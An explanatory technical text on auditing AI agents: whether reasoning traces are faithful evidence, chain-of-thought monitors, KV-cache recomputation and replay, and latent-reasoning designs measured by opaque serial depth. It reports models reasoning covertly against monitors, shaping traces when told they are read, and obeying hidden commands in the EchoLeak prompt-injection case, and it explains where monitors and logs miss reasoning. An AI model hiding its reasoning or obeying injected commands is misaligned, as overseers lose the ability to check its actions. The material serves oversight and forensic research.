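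Models can complete much longer tasks when they can write. Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than GPT-5.5, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on tasks where it could reason and use tools, nearly a hundred times GPT-5.5's horizon without writing. The ratio is only a rough guide because the tasks and models differ.

Some of the benefit of a long trace could come from the extra computation a model performs while writing it, whatever the words are. When researchers padded the prompt with the numbers from 1 to 500, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. The numbers carried no information about the problems, so the gain presumably came from the extra computation the model performed on those tokens.

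### When a hard task forces reasoning into text

The usual argument for treating a trace as evidence is that a model has to write out its work on hard tasks. This is a reply to people who consider traces worthless because models can leave out what influenced them and do several minutes' work in silence. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a standard model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, called its opaque serial depth, before it has to produce a token. In a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results so that later forward passes can use them. The trace then works like scratch paper in long division, where leaving out a needed result would spoil the answer.

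*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems covertly while doing other work. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. It could solve them covertly, but a monitor with access to both the trace and the actions detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can disguise such reasoning as unrelated text. Across OpenAI's wider tests, monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than those given only actions and outputs.

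The reply holds for tasks with many interdependent steps that the model can't do in its head, such as long calculations, large searches and detailed plans with many constraints. It does not hold for favouring one of three options, giving way to a suggestion or recognising that a request looks suspicious. A person can do any of these in seconds, and a current model can apparently do them without writing anything down. Investigators often ask about these things. In the EchoLeak case, a trace in which the model identified the hidden commands and decided to obey them would show that it followed them knowingly. If the trace didn't mention them, the model might still have recognised them.

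Even when a task requires the model to write out its reasoning, the trace may contain mistakes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. This happened with no monitor present and no pressure on the trace, and more often on harder problems. A trace can also reflect the model's reasoning well and still be too difficult for a particular monitor to judge, as *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out. That paper's own monitor, a panel of language models, fell short on security tasks even when given the reference answer. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a long technical trace should therefore ask whether they would have recognised a problem.

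### Grading a trace

Suppose a purchasing agent has to choose one of three freight companies to ship forty pallets. An email it reads says that the operations director "has always liked Northline". The agent books Northline, which costs 6% more than the cheapest quote. The log includes the raw 2,500-token trace, in which the model totals the three quotes with their surcharges and then argues that Northline's faster delivery justifies the price. The trace never mentions the director. An auditor wants to know whether the remark influenced the booking.

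1. **Establish which text the log contains.** Here it is the raw trace. If it were a summary, the summariser could have dropped a mention of the director, and its absence would mean very little.

2. **Grade each claim separately.** The trace contains the totals and an argument about delivery, and it lacks any reference to the remark. A single grade for the whole trace would hide the difference.

3. **Ask whether the model needed to write the reasoning down.** Adding up surcharges for forty pallets takes many dependent steps, so the trace is good evidence of how the model reached its totals. Deferring to a director's taste takes almost no work. The model could have done it without writing anything, so the trace's silence is weak evidence that it didn't.

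4. **Look for anything that could have shaped the trace.** Suppose the system message tells the agent that the compliance team reads its reasoning. That is a reason to give the silence still less weight, particularly if the model has scored highly on tests of control over its trace.

5. **Check the claims against something outside the trace.** The auditor can recalculate the totals from the quotes. To test the remark's influence, they can run the same request fifty times with the remark and fifty times without it, keeping everything else in the agent's input the same.

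Suppose the agent books Northline in 41 of the runs with the remark (82%) and 6 of the runs without it (12%). If the remark never stops the agent from booking Northline, then about 85% of the bookings made with the remark depended on it, since (0.82 − 0.12) / 0.82 ≈ 0.85. The auditor can then report that the remark probably decided the booking and that the argument about delivery probably wasn't enough by itself. The reruns can't prove this for the original booking, which may have been one of the other 15%. If nobody can rerun the model because the provider has retired it, the auditor can still vouch for the arithmetic but should record the remark's influence as unknown.

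## Recomputing cached activations from the recorded text

Rerunning the agent gave the auditor of the freight booking a new conversation each time. If the agent ran on a model with public weights, the auditor could also recompute the original booking's activations from the recorded text. This requires the exact tokens, the same model and some care with settings. It doesn't require a saved KV cache, which can be tens of thousands of times larger than the text.

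### The size of the cache

In a standard model, each token adds this much to the KV cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side within a layer, and the head width is the length of the lists of numbers it uses. In many models, several heads share the same keys and values, so the formula counts only the stored sets. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads of width 64, which gives the 18,432 numbers per token mentioned earlier.

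A larger model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head width of 128 and two bytes per number. Each token's cached keys and values then take 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 32.8 GB. The conversation's text, at roughly four characters per token, takes about 0.4 MB.

Some models run the same layers more than once for each token. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and Raschka, who writes about model design, notes that each pass needs its own cache entries. The formula should therefore use 44 layers for this model.

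Newer designs need far less space. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, put DeepSeek-V4's cache at 9.62 GiB for a million tokens, compared with an estimated 83.9 GiB for a model built like its predecessor, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model that needs even less.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The 80-layer example | 327,680 bytes | 32.8 GB |
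| V3.2 design, two-byte numbers | about 90,000 bytes | about 9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4, two-byte numbers | about 10,000 bytes | about 1 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 89 MB |

The last figure follows from the model's design. Of the 38 layers that can attend to the whole conversation, only four compute their own cache entries for it, and the other 34 reuse those. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry consists of 512 four-bit numbers with their scaling factors (288 bytes) and a shorter list the model uses to choose which entries to attend to (68 bytes). At 356 bytes per entry, the total is 890 bytes per token. The model also keeps a separate, uncompressed cache of the most recent 128 tokens, which doesn't grow with the conversation.

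Even this cache is more than two hundred times the size of the text, but at 89 MB it is small enough to store with a log.

### How long providers keep it

Most providers keep caches for minutes or hours, and an investigation may start weeks later.

| Service | Lifetime of a cache entry |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, as the customer chooses |
| OpenAI, earlier models | Typically 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |
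| Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | At least 72 hours, but only minutes for the cache of recent tokens |

OpenAI may keep entries longer than the 12-hour minimum. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, an entry's lifetime is measured from the start of the request that writes or reads it. If a response takes four minutes to arrive, the customer has about one minute left to reuse a five-minute entry. Anthropic holds entries in memory and deletes them promptly when they expire. An agent that makes requests in quick succession keeps renewing its cache, but the cache may well be gone by the next morning.

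OpenAI doesn't give customers the cached activations, only a lower price and a field, `cached_tokens`, with the number of input tokens charged at the cached rate. OpenAI reuses an entry only if everything up to that point in the request is identical to the earlier one, including the tool definitions and OpenAI's own hidden message. A request with 40,000 cached tokens therefore began with the same 40,000 tokens as an earlier request. If the next request in the conversation has only 2,000, someone may have rewritten the history, but the entry may also have expired, or the request may have reached a machine without a copy. A high count doesn't prove that the server reused the stored activations either, because OpenAI guarantees only the lower price during the entry's minimum lifetime.

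### Determined by the record but not visible in it

If a log contains every token, someone with the model can work out the KV cache from it. Leaving the cache out of the log therefore loses no information, even though the cache may take up gigabytes. Pakniyat's proof, described earlier, establishes this for a standard model with exact arithmetic.

Recomputing the cache from recorded text also works in practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek generates training text on machines that sometimes fail. The software records each token as soon as the model generates it. If a failure destroys the cache, the software feeds the recorded tokens back into the model, which rebuilds the cache and continues from where it stopped.

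Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, prove a version of the claim for working software that rounds its numbers. They built a program for serving models and proved that it maintains this rule:

cache entry at position *p* = f(W, tokens 1 to *p*)

W stands for the weights, the number formats and every feature of the hardware and software that affects the values. The equality is exact to the last bit, whether the program has just computed the entry, kept it from an earlier request or deleted and recomputed it. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as specified.

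The log of a chess game is similar. Someone who has the moves and knows the rules can work out the position after move 30, so a photograph of the board would tell them nothing new. It would be new information to someone who doesn't know the rules. A language model's weights correspond to the rules. The cache has zero entropy given the tokens, the weights and the settings, but not given the tokens alone.

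In the EchoLeak case, investigators wanted to know whether the model had recognised the hidden commands as an attack. Its activations may contain the answer. The email, the rest of the input and the weights determined those activations, but nobody could find them by reading the email. Even with a perfect log, Microsoft's customers could not have recomputed them without the weights.

An investigator who learns that a cache has expired should ask for the complete tokens, including any reasoning trace that the provider withheld, and for the use of the model. The cache can be recomputed only with both.

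The argument doesn't cover models that add random noise to reasoning steps they never write down. When an agent receives a cache from another agent, the argument depends on tokens in the other agent's log. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that communicate by passing caches. It assumes that a cache is approximately equivalent to its tokens only if both agents use the same weights and the same method of encoding positions.

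### Replaying a recorded conversation

Replay means running recorded tokens through the same model again to recompute its activations. Suppose the freight agent used an open-weight model, and its operator kept the full prompt, the raw trace and the booking. The auditor would replay the run as follows.

1. **Recover the exact token numbers.** The model works with numbers that identify entries in its vocabulary, and the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of them. The agent might have generated "Northline" as "North" and "line", while the software that splits text into tokens would choose "Nor", "th" and "line". If the log has only text, the auditor has to guess. The auditor also needs the markers between messages and any text that the software added. DeepSeek-V4's highest reasoning setting, for example, inserts an instruction at the start of the system prompt telling the model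 to be very thorough. A log may show the setting but not the instruction.

2. **Load the same model version.** The weights and number format must match, and ideally the serving software and type of GPU should too. To save memory, people often convert a model's weights to a smaller number format, and a converted copy will produce different activations.

3. **Feed in the recorded tokens without sampling again.** The model computes probabilities for the next token as usual, but the software ignores them and supplies the recorded token. The result doesn't depend on random draws, so the auditor needs no seed. The auditor should also use the freight companies' recorded quotes and not request new ones, and should certainly not book the shipment again. DeepSeek's system for running agents' tools takes the same precaution. When it resumes an interrupted session, it returns the stored results of commands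 that have already run.

4. **Save the activations.** The auditor may need only some of them, such as those at the remark about the operations director and at the point where the model chose Northline. If they want the scores for every possible next token, they can save just the last layer's list and compute the scores from it later. DeepSeek does this in training, because storing more than 100,000 scores for every token would take too much space.

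5. **Compare the recomputed probabilities with the logged ones.** If the log records that "Northline" had a probability of 0.91 and the replay gives 0.90, the two agree well. A replayed probability of 0.20 would suggest that the text, the model or the settings differ from the original.

For a whole reply, the auditor can average the disagreement over its *n* generated tokens:

D ≈ (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

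Here pᵢ is the logged probability of token *i*, and qᵢ is the replayed one. Over many tokens, D estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Temperature must be applied to both sets in the same way, since some software logs probabilities before applying it and some afterwards.

Many logs contain no probabilities, so the auditor can check only whether the recorded tokens are plausible under the replayed model. If the agent ran at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, nearly every recorded token should rank first or very close to it. At higher temperatures the check is weaker, because an unlikely token may have been sampled by chance. A long run of tokens with probabilities of one in a million would still mean something is wrong.

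Replay usually takes much less time than the original run, because the model can process many recorded tokens at once but had to generate them one at a time. Repeating the request until the model books Northline again doesn't recover the original activations, since each attempt produces new reasoning and activations.

DeepSeek has a different reason for not restarting interrupted responses from scratch. Short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting only the unfinished ones would put too many short responses in its training data.

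### Why the recomputed numbers differ slightly

Small differences usually come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

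*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the order varies mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of rows a GPU processes together. Many people attribute the variation to the GPU's processors finishing their work at unpredictable times, but multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The result changed when the batch size did.

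A server handles requests from many customers in one batch, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the batch's size. Splitting them differently changes the rounding, so the last digits of an agent's activations can depend on how many other requests are in the batch, although no information passes between customers. The agent's log doesn't record those other requests, so the auditor can't recreate the batch.

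Rounding differences can be magnified in models with expert sub-networks, where each layer has many small networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selects six from 384. If the sixth and seventh choices have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them. The token then passes through a different network, and its activations can change by much more than the original rounding difference.

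Another cause affects replay in particular. Serving software often uses different code for reading a prompt and for generating a reply, because it can read many tokens at once but generates them one by one. In a replay, the model reads tokens that it originally generated. Qin and colleagues tested this by having a model generate a response, giving the same tokens to a fresh copy of the software as a prompt, and comparing the scores at each of 384 positions. With vLLM's default settings, the scores matched bit for bit at only 53 positions for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and at 5 for Google's Gemma 3-4B.

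These counts include even the smallest possible differences, so they don't mean that most replays fail. To gauge the size of the differences, Thinking Machines Lab compared the probabilities from the software that generated text with those from the software that trained the same 8-billion-parameter model. The divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. The usual range will differ for other models and software, so an auditor should first measure it by replaying a few conversations whose details they know.

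### One thousand answers at temperature zero

Small differences matter when the model generates text because they can change which token ranks first. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It set the temperature to zero, which in principle should have made all the answers the same. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

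All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They split at the next token, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 continuing "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model is continuing from different text, so the answers can diverge further.

Regenerating an answer is therefore a poor way to check a log, even at temperature zero. Even if the original was the most common answer in this test, a new attempt would have matched it about 8% of the time. Replay avoids this problem because the software supplies whatever token the log has, such as "Queens" at token 103, however close the scores were.

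Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation (which rescales activations), matrix multiplication and attention. Ordinary attention code might split a cache of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 or into a different number of pieces, depending on how busy the GPU was. The new code always used pieces of 256, with a shorter one of 232 at the end. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

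In a separate test with a smaller model, the new code took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary code. A better attention routine reduced the new code's time to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times that of the ordinary code.

### Later work on reproducible inference

Other developers soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another program for serving models, and vLLM added a similar one. DeepSeek rewrote the corresponding code for V4 and reports a minimal loss of speed.

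The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for a deterministic answer can force a whole batch onto the slower code and cut the server's throughput by 56%. It proposes generating tokens with the fast code and verifying them afterwards. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps the fast code, but pads batches to control their size. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of methods that make the code independent of batch size.

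Qin and colleagues found that existing deterministic modes don't always give exact results. The table shows the number of exact matches, out of 384, in their test comparing reading with generating.

| Software and mode | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
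| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

FlashAttention 3 and Triton refer to different versions of the attention code. The results depend heavily on the combination of model and code, so an auditor can't assume that a setting called "deterministic" will make a replay exact. Qin and colleagues point out that the mismatches needn't be bugs, because developers designed the deterministic modes mainly to handle changes in batch size.

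Qin and colleagues' own program produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower overall than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both programs. It guarantees consistent results only while the hardware, compiler and number formats stay the same. It doesn't guarantee correct results, since, as Qin and colleagues note, a program that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

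Exact reproducibility would make replay a much stronger check. An auditor could treat a single changed digit as proof that the tokens, model or settings were different, without deciding how much disagreement was normal. But this works only if the operator used a deterministic mode in the original run. If the agent ran on ordinary software in an unknown batch, turning on such a mode only for the replays will make them agree with one another but not necessarily with the original.

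### When a cache also depends on timing

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is an exception to the rule that tokens, weights and numerical settings determine the cache, because DeepSeek keeps the two parts of the cache for different lengths of time.

Suppose an agent stops to ask a manager for approval, and the manager answers two hours later. DeepSeek still has the compressed cache of the whole conversation, but has deleted the cache of the most recent tokens. The first half of the model has 20 layers, and each uses up to 128 tokens of the layer below. To rebuild the deleted cache for these layers exactly, DeepSeek would have to process the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens again. To save time, it processes only the last 128, so the rebuilt cache is approximate.

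The model then uses the approximation to process the manager's answer and stores the results in its cache. If the manager had given the same answer within a minute, the deleted part would probably still have been in memory, and the results would have been different. To reproduce the results exactly, an investigator would have to know where in the text the service resumed from its cache, which message logs don't normally include.

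The second half of the model uses a similar shortcut on every request, approximating its recent cache from the last 128 tokens of the prompt. The result depends on where each prompt ended, so an investigator should feed the model the conversation in its original instalments rather than as one long text.

DeepSeek found that these shortcuts barely affected response quality. A replay that ignores them should be good enough for most questions about what the model was doing, but it won't match the original exactly.

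This problem arises when the service discards or approximates data depending on the time, the load or the space available, as in the earlier case of a system that drops old text but keeps later tokens' keys and values. Compression alone doesn't cause it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rounds its long-range cache to four-bit numbers by the same rule every time, so an investigator who applies that rule gets the same result.

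### How a replay fails

A failed replay still produces activations that look no different from correct ones. The auditor can find most failures by examining the log before the replay and comparing probabilities afterwards.

| Problem | Sign in the log | Sign in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld reasoning | A reasoning token count but no raw trace | Tokens that relied on the missing reasoning become much less likely |
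| Missing instructions or tool definitions | More input tokens than the recorded text accounts for | A poor match from the first reply onwards |
| Retired model | The provider no longer accepts the model's name | Replay is impossible without a copy of the weights |
| Unknown version | A general model name with no date or release number | A poor match in every reply |
| Compressed cache | Usually none; the serving software's settings may show it | Small differences throughout |
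| Partly discarded cache | A long pause, a fall in cached tokens or signs of compaction | A good match up to that point and a worse one afterwards |

Withheld reasoning disrupts recomputation the most. Activations for the text before the gap are still correct, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. But every token after the gap is in the wrong position and attends to a history that lacks the reasoning. For the Paris weather agent, an investigator without the reasoning trace could recompute the activations for the user's question but not those that led to the weather tool call.

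Replacing the withheld reasoning with its summary doesn't reproduce the original activations, because the model would process a different, shorter text. An investigator might instead generate many new reasoning traces and choose one that makes the recorded answer likely. That trace would show one way the model could have reached the answer, but there may be many others.

An unknown model version is easier to identify if the log contains probabilities and the candidates have public weights. Suppose an operator recorded only the name of the model the freight agent used, and the developer released three versions of it that year. The auditor replays the trace with each version and gets average divergences from the logged probabilities of 0.002, 0.31 and 0.44. If known conversations normally give about 0.001, the first version is very probably the right one. If all three gave 0.3 or more, the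 auditor should look for missing text, such as a system message, before concluding that the operator named the wrong model.

When a model with public weights is withdrawn from a service, anyone who kept a copy can still replay its conversations. With a closed model, only the company can do this, so an investigator needs to find out whether it has kept the weights. A customer with a complete set of encrypted reasoning blocks has much of what a replay requires but still relies on the provider to run it.

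## Recognising models that reason without writing

When an auditor replays an ordinary model's conversation, the recorded tokens supply everything that passed from one step to the next, because the model has to turn the result of each forward pass into a token before it can build on it. Some newer models instead feed their own activations back in, or run the same layers several times before producing a token. This latent reasoning never becomes text, so a log can contain every word the model wrote and still lack most of its reasoning. Asking the provider for the missing text won't help, because none was written. Investigators can seldom identify such a model from its log, so they need to find out how it works.

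### Reasoning steps with no tokens

The standard example of a model that reasons without writing is Coconut, which researchers at Meta described in 2024. An ordinary model's next input is the vector (list of numbers) for the token the software has just drawn. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains that Coconut instead feeds the final hidden state, the list of numbers from the last layer, straight back into the first layer. It can do this many times before it goes back to producing tokens.

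Suppose the freight agent had used a Coconut model and taken six latent steps. Its log would show the three quotes, the email and then the Northline booking. The auditor could no longer check the agent's totals against a written trace, because the model would have calculated them in activations that nobody saved. But the auditor couldn't tell from the gap in the log that the model was Coconut, because an ordinary model can also do a few minutes' worth of human work without writing, and a provider can withhold a trace.

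Other designs feed back a mixture of words. In the earlier example, an ordinary model continues "The dog chased" with "cat", "ball" or "car". A method called Soft Thinking, from 2025, multiplies each word's vector by its probability and adds the results:

next input = 0.659 × v(cat) + 0.242 × v(ball) + 0.099 × v(car)

The model continues from a blend that is mostly "cat" and partly "ball". If the software logs only the leading word at each step, the log will look like an ordinary reasoning trace that contains "cat", even though the model never settled on that word.

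A method from 2026 called abstract chain of thought gives a model extra tokens that don't correspond to any human word and trains it to reason with them. A log can record all these tokens, and an investigator can replay them exactly, but nobody can read them.

### Running the same layers again

Models with recurrent depth still write text, but they do extra computation for each token. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. According to Raschka, this takes about as much computation as 192 separate layers, but the model only needs to store the weights of 48.

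In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a research model with two opening layers, four shared layers that repeat and two closing layers. On every loop, the shared layers receive the output of the opening layers along with the result of the previous loop. The developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. At 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, and at 64 it passes through 260. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while performance on programming problems and grade-school mathematics benefited from more loops.

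A looped model can still write a reasoning trace, and its log has the same fields as any other model's. The log lacks the results of each pass and usually the loop count. For a model like Huginn, the loop count is a setting that affects the answer, as temperature does. Two requests with identical text could therefore receive very different amounts of computation without the log showing it.

Some models vary the number of passes for each token. Huginn can stop looping when the probabilities for the next token barely change between passes. Mixture-of-Recursions, another design from 2025, uses a small router to send some tokens through the shared layers once and others two or three times. Ouro has a learned exit gate, but Raschka found that its released code runs all four passes and then selects the output of one.

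A fixed loop count doesn't always limit the length of a chain of latent reasoning. To save memory, some looped models let different passes share space in the KV cache. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gives the example of a model with ten passes and five cache slots. The sixth pass overwrites what the first one stored, so the next token's first pass attends to results from the previous token's sixth. The model can build on those results for five more passes and make the new results available to the following token in the same way. Over 1,000 tokens, a chain of reasoning could run through thousands of passes, although no token had more than ten. The model has to keep producing tokens, but they can be unrelated to the reasoning.

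### Hidden state beside the text

The full-bandwidth transformer, described in August 2026, produces ordinary tokens and also passes activations forward. After sampling a token, it combines that token's vector with the final hidden state from the same step and uses the result as its next input. The log would contain a complete reasoning trace in readable words, but the model would also be working from the hidden states.

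In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, this design shortened reasoning traces on a set of mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. Raschka notes that the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use this channel in place of some of its writing, but it doesn't show that a finished product would do so. The researchers didn't test whether the shorter traces were less faithful.

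Hidden state can last longer than a single answer. Redwood Research considers models that might save activations as memories and load them in later conversations. The later log would contain neither the memory nor the text that produced it, so an investigator would need the saved activations or the logs of every conversation that contributed to them. Test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own weights as it works, causes a similar problem. If an investigator replayed the text with the published weights, the replay would not match the original computation after the first adjustment unless they repeated the adjustments too.

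### Diffusion models

Text diffusion models start with a whole passage of blanks or noise and revise it in steps until it becomes text, rather than writing from left to right. In LLaDA and Dream, two such models, each step takes in a sequence of tokens, some still blank, and produces another, so anyone who saved all the drafts could read them in order. A log that keeps only the finished passage omits these drafts.

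Other diffusion models keep information outside their text drafts. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, passes latent state from step to step alongside the tokens. Plaid works on noisy versions of the vectors that represent words, so it has no draft in words until the end. Redwood Research suspects that even text-only drafts would be harder to follow than an ordinary reasoning trace, because the model can change any part of the passage at any step.

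### Running states that the text can replace

Mamba and DeltaNet, two alternatives to ordinary attention, resemble models that reason without writing. Each keeps a running state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates with every token and never writes down. But an investigator can recompute this state from the tokens in far fewer successive steps than there are tokens.

A savings account shows why. Suppose that each month the bank multiplies the balance by an interest rate and adds a deposit:

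new balance = rate × old balance + deposit

Two months' updates can be written as one update of the same form, with a combined rate and a combined deposit. So one clerk can combine January with February while another combines March with April, and a third can then join their results. Combining 131,072 months this way takes 17 rounds instead of 131,072 successive updates. Mamba's state follows a rule of this kind. DeltaNet's rule is more complicated, and combining its steps takes somewhat longer. In older recurrent networks, the updates don't combine like this, so each one must be computed after the one before.

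Like a KV cache, the running state holds no information beyond what the tokens and weights determine, and it doesn't give the model a long private chain of reasoning. However, Kimi-K3, an open model that uses a form of DeltaNet, has more depth per layer than a standard transformer, which Redwood Research finds "somewhat concerning".

### What replay can recover

Replay can reproduce latent reasoning if every step follows from the recorded tokens, the weights and known settings. For a Coconut model, the auditor would feed in the prompt, pass the final hidden state back as many times as in the original run, and supply the recorded answer.

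| Design | What a log of the text lacks | Can replay recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | All the latent steps | Yes, if the number of steps is known and the software added no noise |
| Mixtures of word vectors | The proportions in each mixture | Yes, if they came directly from the probabilities; no, if the software averaged random draws and didn't save them |
| Looped layers | The results of each pass, and often the loop count | Yes, with the same loop count or stopping rule, unless a pass used unsaved random numbers |
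| Full-bandwidth transformer | The hidden state passed on with each token | Yes, but only one token at a time |
| Diffusion with latent state | The drafts and the latent state | Only with the random numbers from the original run |
| Mamba and DeltaNet | The running state | Yes |

Random noise is the main obstacle to repeating a run. A Coconut model takes the same latent steps whenever it is given the same prompt, so a developer who wants it to try different approaches might add random numbers to the hidden state. Suppose each hidden state in the freight agent's model contains 4,096 numbers, and the software adds noise to all of them at each of six steps. The run then depends on 24,576 random numbers. If the operator saved them, or saved the seed and the exact software that generated them, the auditor can repeat the run. Otherwise, the auditor can recompute the activations for the prompt but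 not the reasoning that followed.

The log doesn't record the noise in a latent step, though it does record the token that the software draws in ordinary sampling, which is also random. Drawing new noise, like generating a new trace to replace a withheld one, gives only an example of how the model could have reached the booking.

Even without noise, latent steps are harder to replay accurately than text because there are no recorded tokens to supply along the way. Each hidden state becomes the next input, so a small rounding error may grow. If the model uses a threshold to determine when to stop looping, a rounding difference near that threshold could also change the number of passes.

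### Measuring opaque serial depth

These designs differ greatly in how much reasoning they allow between one readable word and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. It treats the model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and counts the operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but counts as only three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two, then one.

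The next step is to mark the points in the circuit where a person could read what the model has produced, such as the tokens of its trace. For each readable point *u*, the relevant quantity is the longest path that reaches *u* without passing through another readable point. Opaque serial depth is then

max over *u* of [ min over circuits *C* that compute *u* of (longest path in *C*) ]

Because the definition uses the minimum depth, a clumsily written program doesn't make a model count as deeper than necessary. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of every possible input and its answer would make any model count as shallow.

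Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies, all at once, four numbers by weights, adds the results in two rounds and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

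Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest possible circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They also released a program that produces a bound from a model's code in a few seconds, though its bounds were about 28% higher than those they calculated by hand.

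How depth grows depends heavily on the model's design. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of the text adds at most a few operations per layer. In an older recurrent network, every token adds to the depth. A Coconut model multiplies the depth of a forward pass by the number of latent steps. If a model keeps unreadable memories between conversations, its size alone does not limit its depth.

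### A worked example

Redwood Research built on this definition with stricter rules. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating text, code or other material that people can understand. The developer also must not have added outputs that people can't understand or changed the model to treat tokens as another kind of data. These rules exclude mixtures of word vectors, invented tokens and Coconut's hidden states. They also exclude a model trained to pack its activations into normal-looking sentences and unpack them at the next step.

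For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

Width is the number of entries in each hidden state, length is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms count the rounds needed to add up long lists in pairs. Each layer adds up lists as long as its width when it computes queries, keys and values, when it combines the attention heads, and when it enters the part that processes each token separately. When it leaves that part, it adds up a list four times as long, which takes two more rounds. These four steps account for the four width terms and 2 of the 17. Comparing a query with a key usually means adding 128 products, which takes 7 rounds, and other operations account for the remaining 8. Combining the values from all the tokens gives the length term.

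Take a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, the depth is

80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 × 86 = 6,880

If the model runs all its layers twice for each token, the depth is 13,760. If it takes 1,000 latent steps before writing anything, the depth is 6.88 million. A written trace of 12,000 tokens leaves the depth at 6,880, however much total computation it involves, because a reader can see an intermediate result after every pass.

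By Redwood Research's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The version with two loops is well below that, at the same depth a model with 160 ordinary layers would have. The version with 1,000 latent steps is about 400 times as deep as the deepest of those open models. Depth is therefore useful for identifying the most opaque designs, but it doesn't distinguish a modestly looped model from an ordinary one with more layers.

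Running a model's layers just twice would double its effective depth at once, a large increase by the standards of ordinary development. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Redwood Research combines this with the growth in training compute to estimate that depth increases by about 22% a year, doubling every three or four years.

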